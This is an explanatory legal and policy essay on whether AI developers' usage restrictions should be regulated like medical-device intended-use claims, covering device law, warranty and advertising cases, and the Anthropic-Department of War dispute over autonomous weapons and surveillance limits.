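# Should AI developers' usage restrictions be treated as intended-use labeling claims?

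## AI usage restrictions and the proposal to treat them as label claims

Companies that build large AI models publish usage restrictions, which are rules that forbid using a model for a stated purpose or allow it only under stated conditions, such as review by a qualified person. Many restrictions cover conduct like fraud, which would be wrong however well the model worked. Others cover lawful and often useful work, such as medical advice, where a mistake by the model could hurt someone. Some of these reflect a judgement that the model is not reliable enough for the work.

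Sellers of medical devices make similar judgements and print them on labels. Device law requires sellers to support the uses they name with evidence, limits how they may promote other uses, and lets doctors depart from the label. Lawmakers could put AI usage restrictions under similar rules. Whether they should depends partly on the law and partly on what tests of AI can show.

### Models, developers and deployers

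A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data instead of for a single task, so that many different products can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model from the system built around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. People use the system, and the same model can behave quite differently in another company's product with other instructions and filters.

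Members of the public usually reach a model through a chat product like ChatGPT. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers and receive answers. A shop can run a customer-service chatbot this way without having a copy of the model. Some developers also let people download a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Meta released Muse Glimmer this way in August 2026 for people to run on their own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

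The developer is the company that makes the model. The deployer is whoever puts it to use in a product or service, internally or for customers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, makes a similar distinction. If a hospital builds a triage assistant on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer, the hospital is the deployer and the triage nurse is a user. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT.

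An evaluation is a structured test of what a model or product does. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a red-team exercise in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, or a trial with real users. Evaluations can measure whether a model can do a task or how reliably it does it, and people easily confuse the two. A model that works out a drug dose correctly once has shown that it can do the task. Its reliability is how often it gets doses right across the requests nurses actually type, with misspellings and missing details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" because pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

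### How usage policies bind, and who enforces them

A usage policy is the document in which a developer publishes its restrictions. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Fifteen developers put their restrictions in their general terms of service, ten had a standalone document, and five wrote the rules into a model's licence.

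How a usage restriction binds users depends on which document contains it. Customers of a hosted model accept terms of service that make the usage policy part of the contract. Someone who downloads weights may never open an account, so the developer relies on a copyright licence instead. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for example, makes compliance with the usage policy a condition of using the model. Developers also publish model cards, short technical descriptions that often list "intended" and "out-of-scope" uses. Klyman points out that a model card is not an enforceable contract, even though these lists look like restrictions.

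A model card can specify intended uses even when the licence doesn't restrict use, as with Muse Glimmer. Meta released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that Klyman counts among those without use restrictions. The model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, has sections on intended use, out-of-scope use and limitations. In it, Meta warns that its testing "has not, and could not, cover all scenarios" and tells developers to run safety tests for their own applications.

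Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions in the 30 policies. Developers showed little agreement on what to restrict. Twenty-six explicitly prohibited misinformation and 26 prohibited harassment, but only 8 restricted medical advice. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 restrictions, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained 6. Developers that released their weights prohibited more uses on average than those that did not, 24.5 against 20. One explanation Klyman offers is that a long list has little downside when the developer often cannot enforce it against individual users.

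Developers can enforce usage restrictions most easily when they run the model themselves, because requests pass through their own computers. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic monitors for violations and may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. According to its help page for the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google combines automated detection with human review, notifies violators, may restrict their whole Google account after repeated violations, and allows appeals.

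Developers lose most of their ability to enforce usage restrictions once model weights are on someone else's machine. In its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, Meta asks people to report violations by email. A developer that learned of a breach might still struggle in court. Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, and cites an argument that developers cannot sue people who received a model second-hand. Klyman nonetheless expects most businesses to comply, because their lawyers dislike the risk. Cloud companies resell access to many developers' models under their own usage policies, and in 2024 Klyman found little evidence that they were building tools to enforce each developer's rules.

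Outsiders could see very little of this enforcement. According to Klyman, of 14 developers that had prepared transparency reports, 10 disclosed some high-level detail about enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether they gave reasons. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Those figures are dated, and the more recent evidence covers transparency in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had dropped from 58 out of 100 to about 40 in a year, although the companies and indicators were partly new. Companies tended to publish evaluation results but gave limited detail about their methods. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model can score well on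 questions that were in its training data.

### The policies in late 2026

Several large developers have rewritten their policies since Klyman's survey. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Anthropic divides its rules into prohibitions for everyone, requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for particular products such as chatbots and services for minors. The high-risk requirements cover eleven areas, including medical treatment, credit and immigration status. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it or carries it out, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions wholly in that person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim.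 For hardware that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop the machine, and its safety limits must work independently of the model.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. The company forbids customers to build tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and has a comparable rule against automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights without human supervision.

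In medicine, law and finance, these three companies mostly set conditions on use rather than ban it. None of them cites a test result or an error rate in its policy to explain its restrictions. Anthropic comes closest to a general statement about fitness for purpose when it cautions that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases."

The rules also change quickly, and large customers can negotiate them. An earlier Anthropic notice, *Usage policy update*, limited the company's high-risk requirements to consumer-facing output, but they now apply to anyone who uses its products in the listed ways. Anthropic may tailor restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions that apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions.

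### A device sold for a stated use

Suppose a company wants to sell an arm cuff for measuring adults' blood pressure at home. *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (2024) explains that in the United States, the seller of a medical product generally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve, clear or otherwise authorise each intended use before marketing the product for it. Intended use means, roughly, what the seller objectively intends the product for. The company would therefore gather evidence that the cuff's readings in adults agree closely with those of a trusted instrument. The cuff's labeling, meaning its label and the written material that comes with it, would state the intended use and could warn against others. To advertise the cuff for newborns later, the company would need evidence about newborns and a new FDA decision.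 A doctor who thought the cuff good enough for a particular child could still legally use it, but the company may not promote this off-label use.

### The argument in five premises

*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, a 2024 study of what developers write about the models they share, briefly likens restrictions on a model's use to the cautions around off-label use of medicines. A lawyer at the firm Clifford Chance went a little further in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, imagining a market in which AI companies advertise their products by intended use as well as performance. The case for writing the comparison into law needs more than a resemblance.

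1. **Some usage restrictions assert that a model is not reliable enough for a use.** Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons is a candidate: Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) describes the restriction, and AiNews' *Pentagon demands Anthropic remove Claude AI safeguards in military dispute* names reliability among the company's concerns.
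2. **Device law shows how stated uses can be tied to evidence.** The cuff's maker cannot simply announce that the cuff works on adults. It has to have grounds, and a regulator can ask to see them.
3. **The differences between devices and general-purpose models do not break that tie.** A cuff does one thing. A foundation model does thousands, its developer may update it often, and deployers change how it behaves. A defender of the proposal accepts all this and holds that a stated use can still answer to evidence.
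4. **Evaluations can supply the evidence for a particular use.** A high score on a medical exam would not be enough. The tests would have to show how often the model does the task acceptably, under the conditions in which people will rely on it.
5. **Holding developers to it would do more good than harm.** The hoped-for gains are fewer injuries and better-informed deployers. Against them stand the cost of testing, the delay to useful products, and whatever developers do to avoid the new duties, including rewording their policies.

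If all five premises hold, the law should treat a restriction based on unreliability as a claim about the product and hold the developer responsible for it, much as it holds a device maker responsible for a label. The argument depends on all five. If no restriction conveyed anything about reliability, there would be no claim to regulate. If evaluations could not measure reliability for a particular use, developers would have to provide evidence that nobody could produce.

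### A weak version and a strong one

The burden on developers depends on the duty that lawmakers attach to the claim. In the weak version, a developer that restricts a use must disclose the evidence behind the restriction. For example, a developer that forbids unreviewed medical advice because its model makes too many mistakes would have to publish its test results, including which version it tested, on what cases, and how often and how badly the model erred. If it had run no tests and was acting out of caution, it would have to say so. The duty applies only to restrictions the developer chooses to write. It leaves unmentioned uses open and doesn't require anyone to get permission.

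In the strong version, no one may offer a model for a use without authorisation for that use. A use that nobody has addressed is therefore closed, whereas the weak version leaves it open. The hospital's triage assistant could not be sold to other hospitals until an authority had examined and accepted the evidence for triage. Evaluations would have to be much better than under the weak version, which lets a developer disclose poor evidence and still comply. An authority needs evidence good enough to decide whether to authorise the use.

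OpenAI used to run something like the strong version itself. Until October 2022, according to the changelog to its policies, developers building applications on its models had to submit them and wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the wait that month and the registration requirement two weeks later, and turned to monitoring instead. It still requires review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. But OpenAI was approving uses of its own product, and the strong version would give that decision to someone other than the seller. *Safe before sale* (2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute discussion paper on the oversight of foundation models, contains an earlier, related idea.

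An authority would also have to decide whether it was authorising the foundation model or the product a deployer had made from it. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes an approach in an FDA paper under which assessors would examine the final user-facing device, as configured for real use, rather than the foundation model. Under that approach, the hospital would have to provide the evidence for its triage assistant, even though OpenAI had trained the underlying model.

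## Which usage restrictions say something about reliability

The first premise of the argument is that some usage restrictions are claims that a model is not reliable enough for a use. Checking this takes some interpretation because developers rarely explain their restrictions. One way to infer a developer's reason is to ask whether a better model would remove it. A better model would solve the problem if the developer's objection is that the model makes too many mistakes, but it may make things worse if the objection is that the use is cruel or oppressive.

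### Four reasons for restricting a use

The table applies this test to clauses from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and from Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, an older model whose terms Meta still posts. The reasons are mostly inferred from the clauses' wording.

| Likely reason | Examples | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model may fail at the task | Meta bars operating heavy machinery. Anthropic requires a separate controller to enforce limits on a machine's speed, force or dose. | A model that fails rarely enough |
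| The task does harm even if the model succeeds | Google bars phishing and malware. OpenAI bars scoring people on their social behaviour. | Nothing about the model's accuracy |
| The law requires a professional | Meta bars the unlicensed practice of any profession. OpenAI bars tools that give others licensed advice without a licensed professional. | A change in licensing law |
| The developer is protecting its business | Anthropic bars training other AI models on its models' outputs without permission. | A change in the developer's commercial interests |

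Meta's usage restrictions list heavy machinery alongside guns, illegal drugs and self-harm. But operating a crane is ordinary work, and the obvious danger is that a model will do it badly. Anthropic's rules for machinery also suggest a concern about reliability. They require equipment to stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, a sensible requirement for a controller that might fail.

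Clauses that require a human reviewer usually exist for several reasons. Anthropic wants the reviewer to have the training or experience to evaluate the output, presumably because some outputs will need correcting. The reviewer must also hold a licence where the law requires one, and the reviewer, rather than Anthropic, remains responsible for the accuracy of what the customer delivers. Read as a statement about reliability, such a clause would mean that the model is good enough only with a competent reviewer. Evidence for that would have to cover the reviewer as well as the model.

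Anthropic's exceptions give some clues about which reason matters most. It requires review of important exam grading but exempts multiple-choice tests, and it exempts models that apply a fixed formula without judging the individual. In both cases, the model has less room to go wrong. Anthropic exempts decisions wholly in someone's favour for a different reason. Wrongly approving an insurance claim is as much an error as wrongly rejecting one, but it doesn't hurt the claimant. Anthropic also bans its models from making or suggesting decisions about arrest or sentencing, even with a reviewer. If errors were the only worry, a judge could review a sentencing recommendation much as a bank officer reviews a loan.

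Some restrictions depend on the law and have little to do with how well a model performs. An earlier version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred customers from using its models in clinical practice, to give medical advice, or in any way that needed clearance from a medical-device regulator. A use may need clearance no matter how well the model performs it. Meta's licence for Llama 4, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, excludes people and companies based in the European Union from using the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but makes an exception for end users of products that contain them. The models presumably work as well inside the EU as outside it, so Meta is more likely to be concerned about legal exposure.

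A stated reason isn't always the whole reason, either. OpenAI forbids customers from using its outputs to train models meant as substitutes for its own, explaining that such training can copy a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That may well be true, but a model trained for a purpose that doesn't compete with OpenAI could lack safeguards too, and the ban doesn't cover it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

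The clearest example of a restriction defended on grounds of reliability comes from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for work with the department was looser than the commercial one, and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce them by technical means. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace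 its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained that today's best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons," meaning weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable. He therefore did not object to the use in principle, and better performance would meet much of his concern, though he also wanted oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist.

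He argued publicly against mass domestic surveillance on different grounds, calling it incompatible with democratic values and saying the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a more capable model would increase that danger.

In private the two arguments overlapped more. Amodei told the department by email that, based on Claude's training and testing, Anthropic did not think it was safe for either use. One worry was about malfunction, that surveillance with Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended." The same court's March ruling, reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, summarised Anthropic's position on both uses as Claude being "not ready for safe use." Anthropic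 also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values," without exempting the weapons limit.

Amodei's public statement contains no test result or error rate. In his emails, he said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes." The department had some evidence of its own, because it and cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those evaluations.

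The department mainly argued about who should decide. When Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications* (2026) describes the department's underlying view that elected leaders and commanders should make operational decisions, within the law, whatever a company's usage policy says. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. By his account, the department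 was insisting on its authority over uses it had no plans for.

Officials also made practical arguments. One told Axios that the two categories had large grey areas and that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic would be unworkable. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses still creates uncertainty for commanders.

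One incident shows how much the reason for an objection can matter. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The government's record did not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, that the task was legal, or that it was right. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A commander who hears that a tool may fail needs to know how and how often, while one who hears that the supplier has a moral objection needs to know whether it will keep supplying the tool.

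Anthropic refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for vendors that might compromise military systems. He later formally designated the company under two laws, which is why two courts have ruled. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one designation. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it due process and gone beyond the statute.

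The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which the majority read the second law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

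On the majority's reading, a supplier can be excluded for a restriction based on careful testing as easily as for one based on politics. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

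### Whether "do not use for X" means "unreliable for X"

Amodei plainly asserts unreliability in his statement about weapons. Most restrictions come with no such statement, so the premise would cover many more of them if a prohibition alone counted as an assertion of unreliability.

There is a case for reading prohibitions as statements about reliability. In its evidence to the court, Anthropic described its usage policy as covering "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready." Restrictions also cost developers money. Anthropic kept its two limits with a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million at stake, and a company that turns away lawful, paying work presumably knows something about its product that worries it. In medicine or finance, where the work itself is beneficial, the most likely worry is that the model will make mistakes. The law firm Baker Donelson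 told clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the 2025 changes to OpenAI's rule about licensed advice draw attention to the chance of incorrect output.

But the same note describes the changes as essentially an attempt to limit liability, and points out that users could still ask ChatGPT for medical and legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* likewise describes such clauses as a way for developers to shift the burden of claims to users. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a place to take health questions when it released GPT-5, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. If OpenAI thought the model was too unreliable for those questions, it could have trained the model to decline them.

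OpenAI has since narrowed the rule, and its current policy forbids building or offering tools that give *other people* tailored advice without a professional. The clause does not cover someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash, but it does cover a company that sells a rash-diagnosis chatbot built on the same model. The model might give that person and the company's customer the same answer, with the same chance of being wrong. There can be good reasons to treat the two cases differently, since customers may trust a product sold for diagnosis more than they should. But the difference is in how people will use the answer, and the clause gives no information about how often the answer is wrong.

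Restrictions also don't vary with the model. Google last modified its policy in December 2024 and has released several generations of Gemini since then. If Google meant its rule against unsupervised decisions in healthcare or finance as a statement of an error rate, it should have revisited the wording as the rate changed. OpenAI has used one set of policies for all its products since October 2025, so the same rule applies to its weakest and strongest models. Developers vary restrictions by customer too, as Anthropic did when it let the Department of War use Claude for offensive cyber operations.

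The stronger argument is that a prohibition alone doesn't show that a model is unreliable, although the developer's explanation of it might. A disclosure duty would therefore have to be based on the explanation. It would cover Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons but not Meta's rule on heavy machinery, because Meta hasn't given unreliability as a reason for that rule. It would also give developers an incentive to explain less, which would hurt buyers, since Amodei's explanation of Anthropic's limit was more useful to a buyer than the rule alone.

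### Whether silence about Y means "reliable for Y"

The other inference is from the absence of a restriction. A company that wants to use Claude to plan warehouse deliveries and finds nothing against it in the usage policy might conclude that Anthropic considers Claude good enough for the job.

The best argument for this is how detailed some policies are. Anthropic names eleven high-risk areas and lists work that its requirements don't cover, such as general legal information and advice on sleep or exercise. A reader could reasonably think that Anthropic had considered the neighbouring uses and was comfortable with them. Klyman notes that sixteen companies have also promised, as part of the White House's voluntary AI commitments, to publicly report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and the limitations that affect them.

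However, nobody has tested a foundation model on every task its users will think of, and a developer can't warn about failures it hasn't found. The length of a list of prohibited uses is also a poor guide to reliability. According to Klyman, the Technology Innovation Institute had a fairly minimal policy in 2024, while Stability AI, another developer that releases its weights, listed more than 45 prohibited uses. This difference doesn't imply that the institute's model was safe for everything that only Stability AI prohibited. Klyman also found that some developers have no usage policy because they intend their models only for research or released them in a rush with incomplete documentation. In those cases, the lack of a policy may mean that the developer has done less checking.

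Some developers explicitly reject the inference that they support any use they don't prohibit. Meta's model card for Llama 4, which ConductAtlas quotes, puts out of scope any use in "languages or capabilities beyond those explicitly referenced as supported." Anthropic gives a weaker, general caution that its products may not suit every use. A medical label makes this inference unnecessary because it states what the product is for alongside its contraindications, the cases in which the product should not be used. Usage policies mostly list prohibitions without stating what the product is for.

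So when a usage policy doesn't mention a use, the omission is even weaker evidence about reliability than a prohibition. A buyer may still think a model is reliable for deliveries, but that impression would come mainly from the developer's marketing.

### What a restriction already is in law

A usage restriction is primarily a contract term. The developer doesn't have to produce evidence for it, just as a landlord can ban pets without proving that dogs damage floors. By restricting some uses, the developer also makes no promise about how well the model performs in the others.

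Warranty law deals with promises about performance. Under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales law that almost every US state has adopted, a seller's factual statement about goods becomes an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the deal. A buyer may also get implied warranties that the seller never wrote down. One is that the goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. Another is that they are fit for the buyer's particular purpose, which applies when the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement to choose suitable goods.

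A usage restriction can work like a disclaimer of that last warranty. If a hospital agrees not to use a model for unreviewed diagnosis, it will struggle to argue that it relied on the developer's judgement that the model was fit for that use. Sellers can also exclude implied warranties with general wording such as "as is," but they have much less freedom to disclaim a specific promise. If a developer guarantees that its model reads X-rays correctly 99% of the time, a general disclaimer elsewhere in the contract does not cancel the guarantee.

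It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI, because Article 2 covers goods and courts disagree about whether that includes software, especially software that runs on the seller's computers. Warranty law also gives buyers a claim when a product is worse than the seller promised, but not when it is better, so a developer risks little by restricting a use its model handles well.

Advertising law has a similar tilt, but it is closer to the device regime because it requires evidence. In a 1984 policy statement on substantiation, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said that advertisers need a reasonable basis for an objective claim, express or implied, *before* making it. The amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect.

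The FTC applied this to AI in its 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing, and that the underlying model was trained only for academic writing. Workado settled, and the order forbids it from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence. The case shows how a reliability claim can fail by being too broad, since good results on academic essays would not have supported a claim about web pages and marketing copy.

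Texas reached a similar result with Pieces Technologies in 2024. Pieces sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 (a hallucination is something the model made up). The state's attorney general concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that for five years, if it advertises such a measure, it will explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about harmful uses and misuses that it knows of or reasonably could know of. Those duties are close to the weak version of the labeling proposal, but the attorney general stepped in because of a favourable number in an advertisement. Banning a hospital use without giving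 a reason would not have prompted the same inquiry.

The FTC distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in its 1984 decision on International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel when someone opened the fuel cap. A seller deceives buyers if leaving out a fact makes what it does say misleading. Offering a product for sale can also imply that it is reasonably fit for its intended uses. Otherwise, the FTC was reluctant to treat silence as a false statement, since buyers may have no particular belief about the matter. It found the company's failure to warn unfair rather than deceptive. This suggests that a gap in an AI usage policy is not by itself a claim of reliability, but that general advertising might make it part of one.

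Several states are now suing OpenAI over general claims of that sort. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced on 14 October 2026. The suits are separate but share lawyers and much of their text. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims for products that were harmful, particularly to children. They also allege that it falsely described its product as "trustworthy and reliable," and their examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Florida had brought similar claims in June, and Texas sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Private plaintiffs have also sued over injuries.

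"Trustworthy and reliable" is much vaguer than 98% or one in 100,000, and sellers often defend vague praise as opinion that no reasonable buyer would take as fact. The states will have a stronger case if they can show that OpenAI's words and design led people to trust its product with particular things, such as a child's safety or a question about medication. OpenAI could point to its rules on licensed advice and high-stakes decisions as evidence that it told users about the product's limits, but it would then be asking the courts to treat its usage restrictions as statements about what its models cannot safely do.

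## Intended use in medical-device law, and whether a disclaimer settles it

Sellers of drugs and medical devices have for decades tried to defend themselves by saying their products were not for medical use, because a product with no medical use is largely outside the FDA's authority over medical products. Courts and the FDA have had to decide how much weight such a statement deserves. Their answer now matters to AI companies such as OpenAI, which invite people to bring health questions to a chatbot but say it is not for diagnosis.

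### How US law finds a product's intended use

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device by its purpose. The definition, quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, covers an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. It also covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition does not depend on how well the article works, so an inaccurate blood pressure cuff is still a device. A kitchen scale, however accurate, is not a device unless somebody sells it for a medical purpose.

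A change of intent can therefore change a product's legal status even when the product stays the same. Industrial silicone is outside the FDA's jurisdiction, but the government prosecuted a clinic operator who injected liquid silicone into people to enlarge body parts. The FDA gives this example in *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021), the Federal Register notice in which it issued its current rule on intended use.

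That rule, 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. Their spoken or written statements, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which they distribute it may show that intent. The regulation defines the phrase only for a handful of labeling rules, but the FDA uses the same kinds of evidence to decide whether something is a device.

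"Objective" means a seller's private wishes don't decide a product's intended use. In one criminal trial, the judge told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude about the seller's intentions from all the relevant information. The FDA's examples show how a product's design can be evidence of its intended use. A company might say a stent is for one purpose but size it for another. It might sell an ultrasonic "massager," although ultrasonic waves don't physically massage tissue. A name like "CardioCalm" is also evidence, because it implies an effect on the heart.

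A product's intended uses can also change as it passes from one company to another. A distributor or seller that intends a product for different uses than the manufacturer did must supply labeling for the new uses. This rule fits foundation models quite well. A developer may sell access to a general model without any medical purpose, and a deployer may then sell a rash-diagnosis chatbot built on it. The deployer's intentions make the chatbot a device, whatever the developer wrote about the model.

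### Disclaimers that did not work

In three cases, courts treated products as drugs despite the sellers' disclaimers. One vendor labelled cocaine substitutes as incense, "not for drug use," but the appeals court wrote that self-serving labels could not "mask the vendor's true intent." A head shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana marked "not for human consumption," and a website sold human growth hormone and the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis "for research only." Juries convicted the people behind the shop and the website.

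The same reasoning applies to devices. A court in Puerto Rico held that a company's latex gloves were devices, even though the company said it did not intend them for medical procedures. Its only customer, the US government, bought the gloves solely for medical use, and the cornstarch stored with them was a type that manufacturers use only with medical gloves.

Some companies dispute the FDA's approach. One commenter on the 2021 rule argued that only promotional claims in the marketplace can establish intended use. The FDA replied that a seller could then escape regulation by leaving out its claims or making false ones. It cited four dissenting Supreme Court justices who had pointed out that Congress wrote "intended" in the statute, not "claimed." The majority in that case left the question open. A long line of lower-court decisions supports the FDA's position, but no Supreme Court ruling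 does.

These cases are also easier than a chatbot's. The Duluth shop's label was a sham because nobody bought its products to scent a room. People use ChatGPT to write emails and plan holidays, so a statement that it isn't for diagnosis could be sincere. The FDA accepts that claims matter more for some products than others. Honey has no therapeutic effect, so only a claim that it cures disease makes it a drug, whereas a hidden prescription ingredient shows the seller's purpose without any claim. A general-purpose chatbot is closer to honey. Its ability to discuss symptoms is a by-product of training on broad data, so it is much weaker evidence of the developer's intent than a hidden drug is of the seller's.

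### The disputed sentence about knowledge

Companies usually know how customers use their products. For decades, if a manufacturer knew that buyers would use a device for purposes other than those it was offered for, the regulation required the manufacturer to provide adequate labeling for those purposes. Shapiro (2021), in *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, explains why device makers objected. Doctors may lawfully use an authorized device off-label, but a manufacturer cannot add that use to the label without getting it cleared or approved. Read literally, the requirement could have made a manufacturer's lawful sales unlawful as soon as the manufacturer learned of the off-label use.

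In 2015 the FDA proposed deleting the sentence, but its final rule of January 2017 kept it and, in Shapiro's view, arguably strengthened it. After a petition against the rule, the FDA postponed it and asked for more comments, then suspended the changes indefinitely in March 2018. It proposed a new rule in September 2020 and issued a final rule on 2 August 2021, which took effect that September.

The 2021 rule removed the duty and added a limiting clause to an earlier sentence of the regulation. Under that sentence, intent can still be shown by circumstances in which a seller knows people use its product for an unlabelled purpose. Under the new clause, the FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its device that way. Shapiro had wanted the FDA to strike "solely," so that knowledge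 of off-label use would never count. The FDA refused because it wanted to be able to combine such knowledge with other evidence.

### What the proviso leaves for a chatbot

The proviso applies only if the device is already approved, cleared, otherwise authorised, or exempt from premarket notification, and the people using it in the new way are health care providers. A consumer chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed meets neither condition. In a footnote to the 2021 notice, the FDA confirmed that its position on knowledge does not extend to products not yet legally marketed for a medical use. A chatbot company could try to argue that its product is a device of an exempt type, but it would have to concede that the product is a device.

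The FDA could treat OpenAI's knowledge that people ask ChatGPT for diagnoses as evidence of intent, and the regulation does not rule out relying on that evidence alone. The FDA wrote that a single piece of evidence may settle a product's intended use in some cases.

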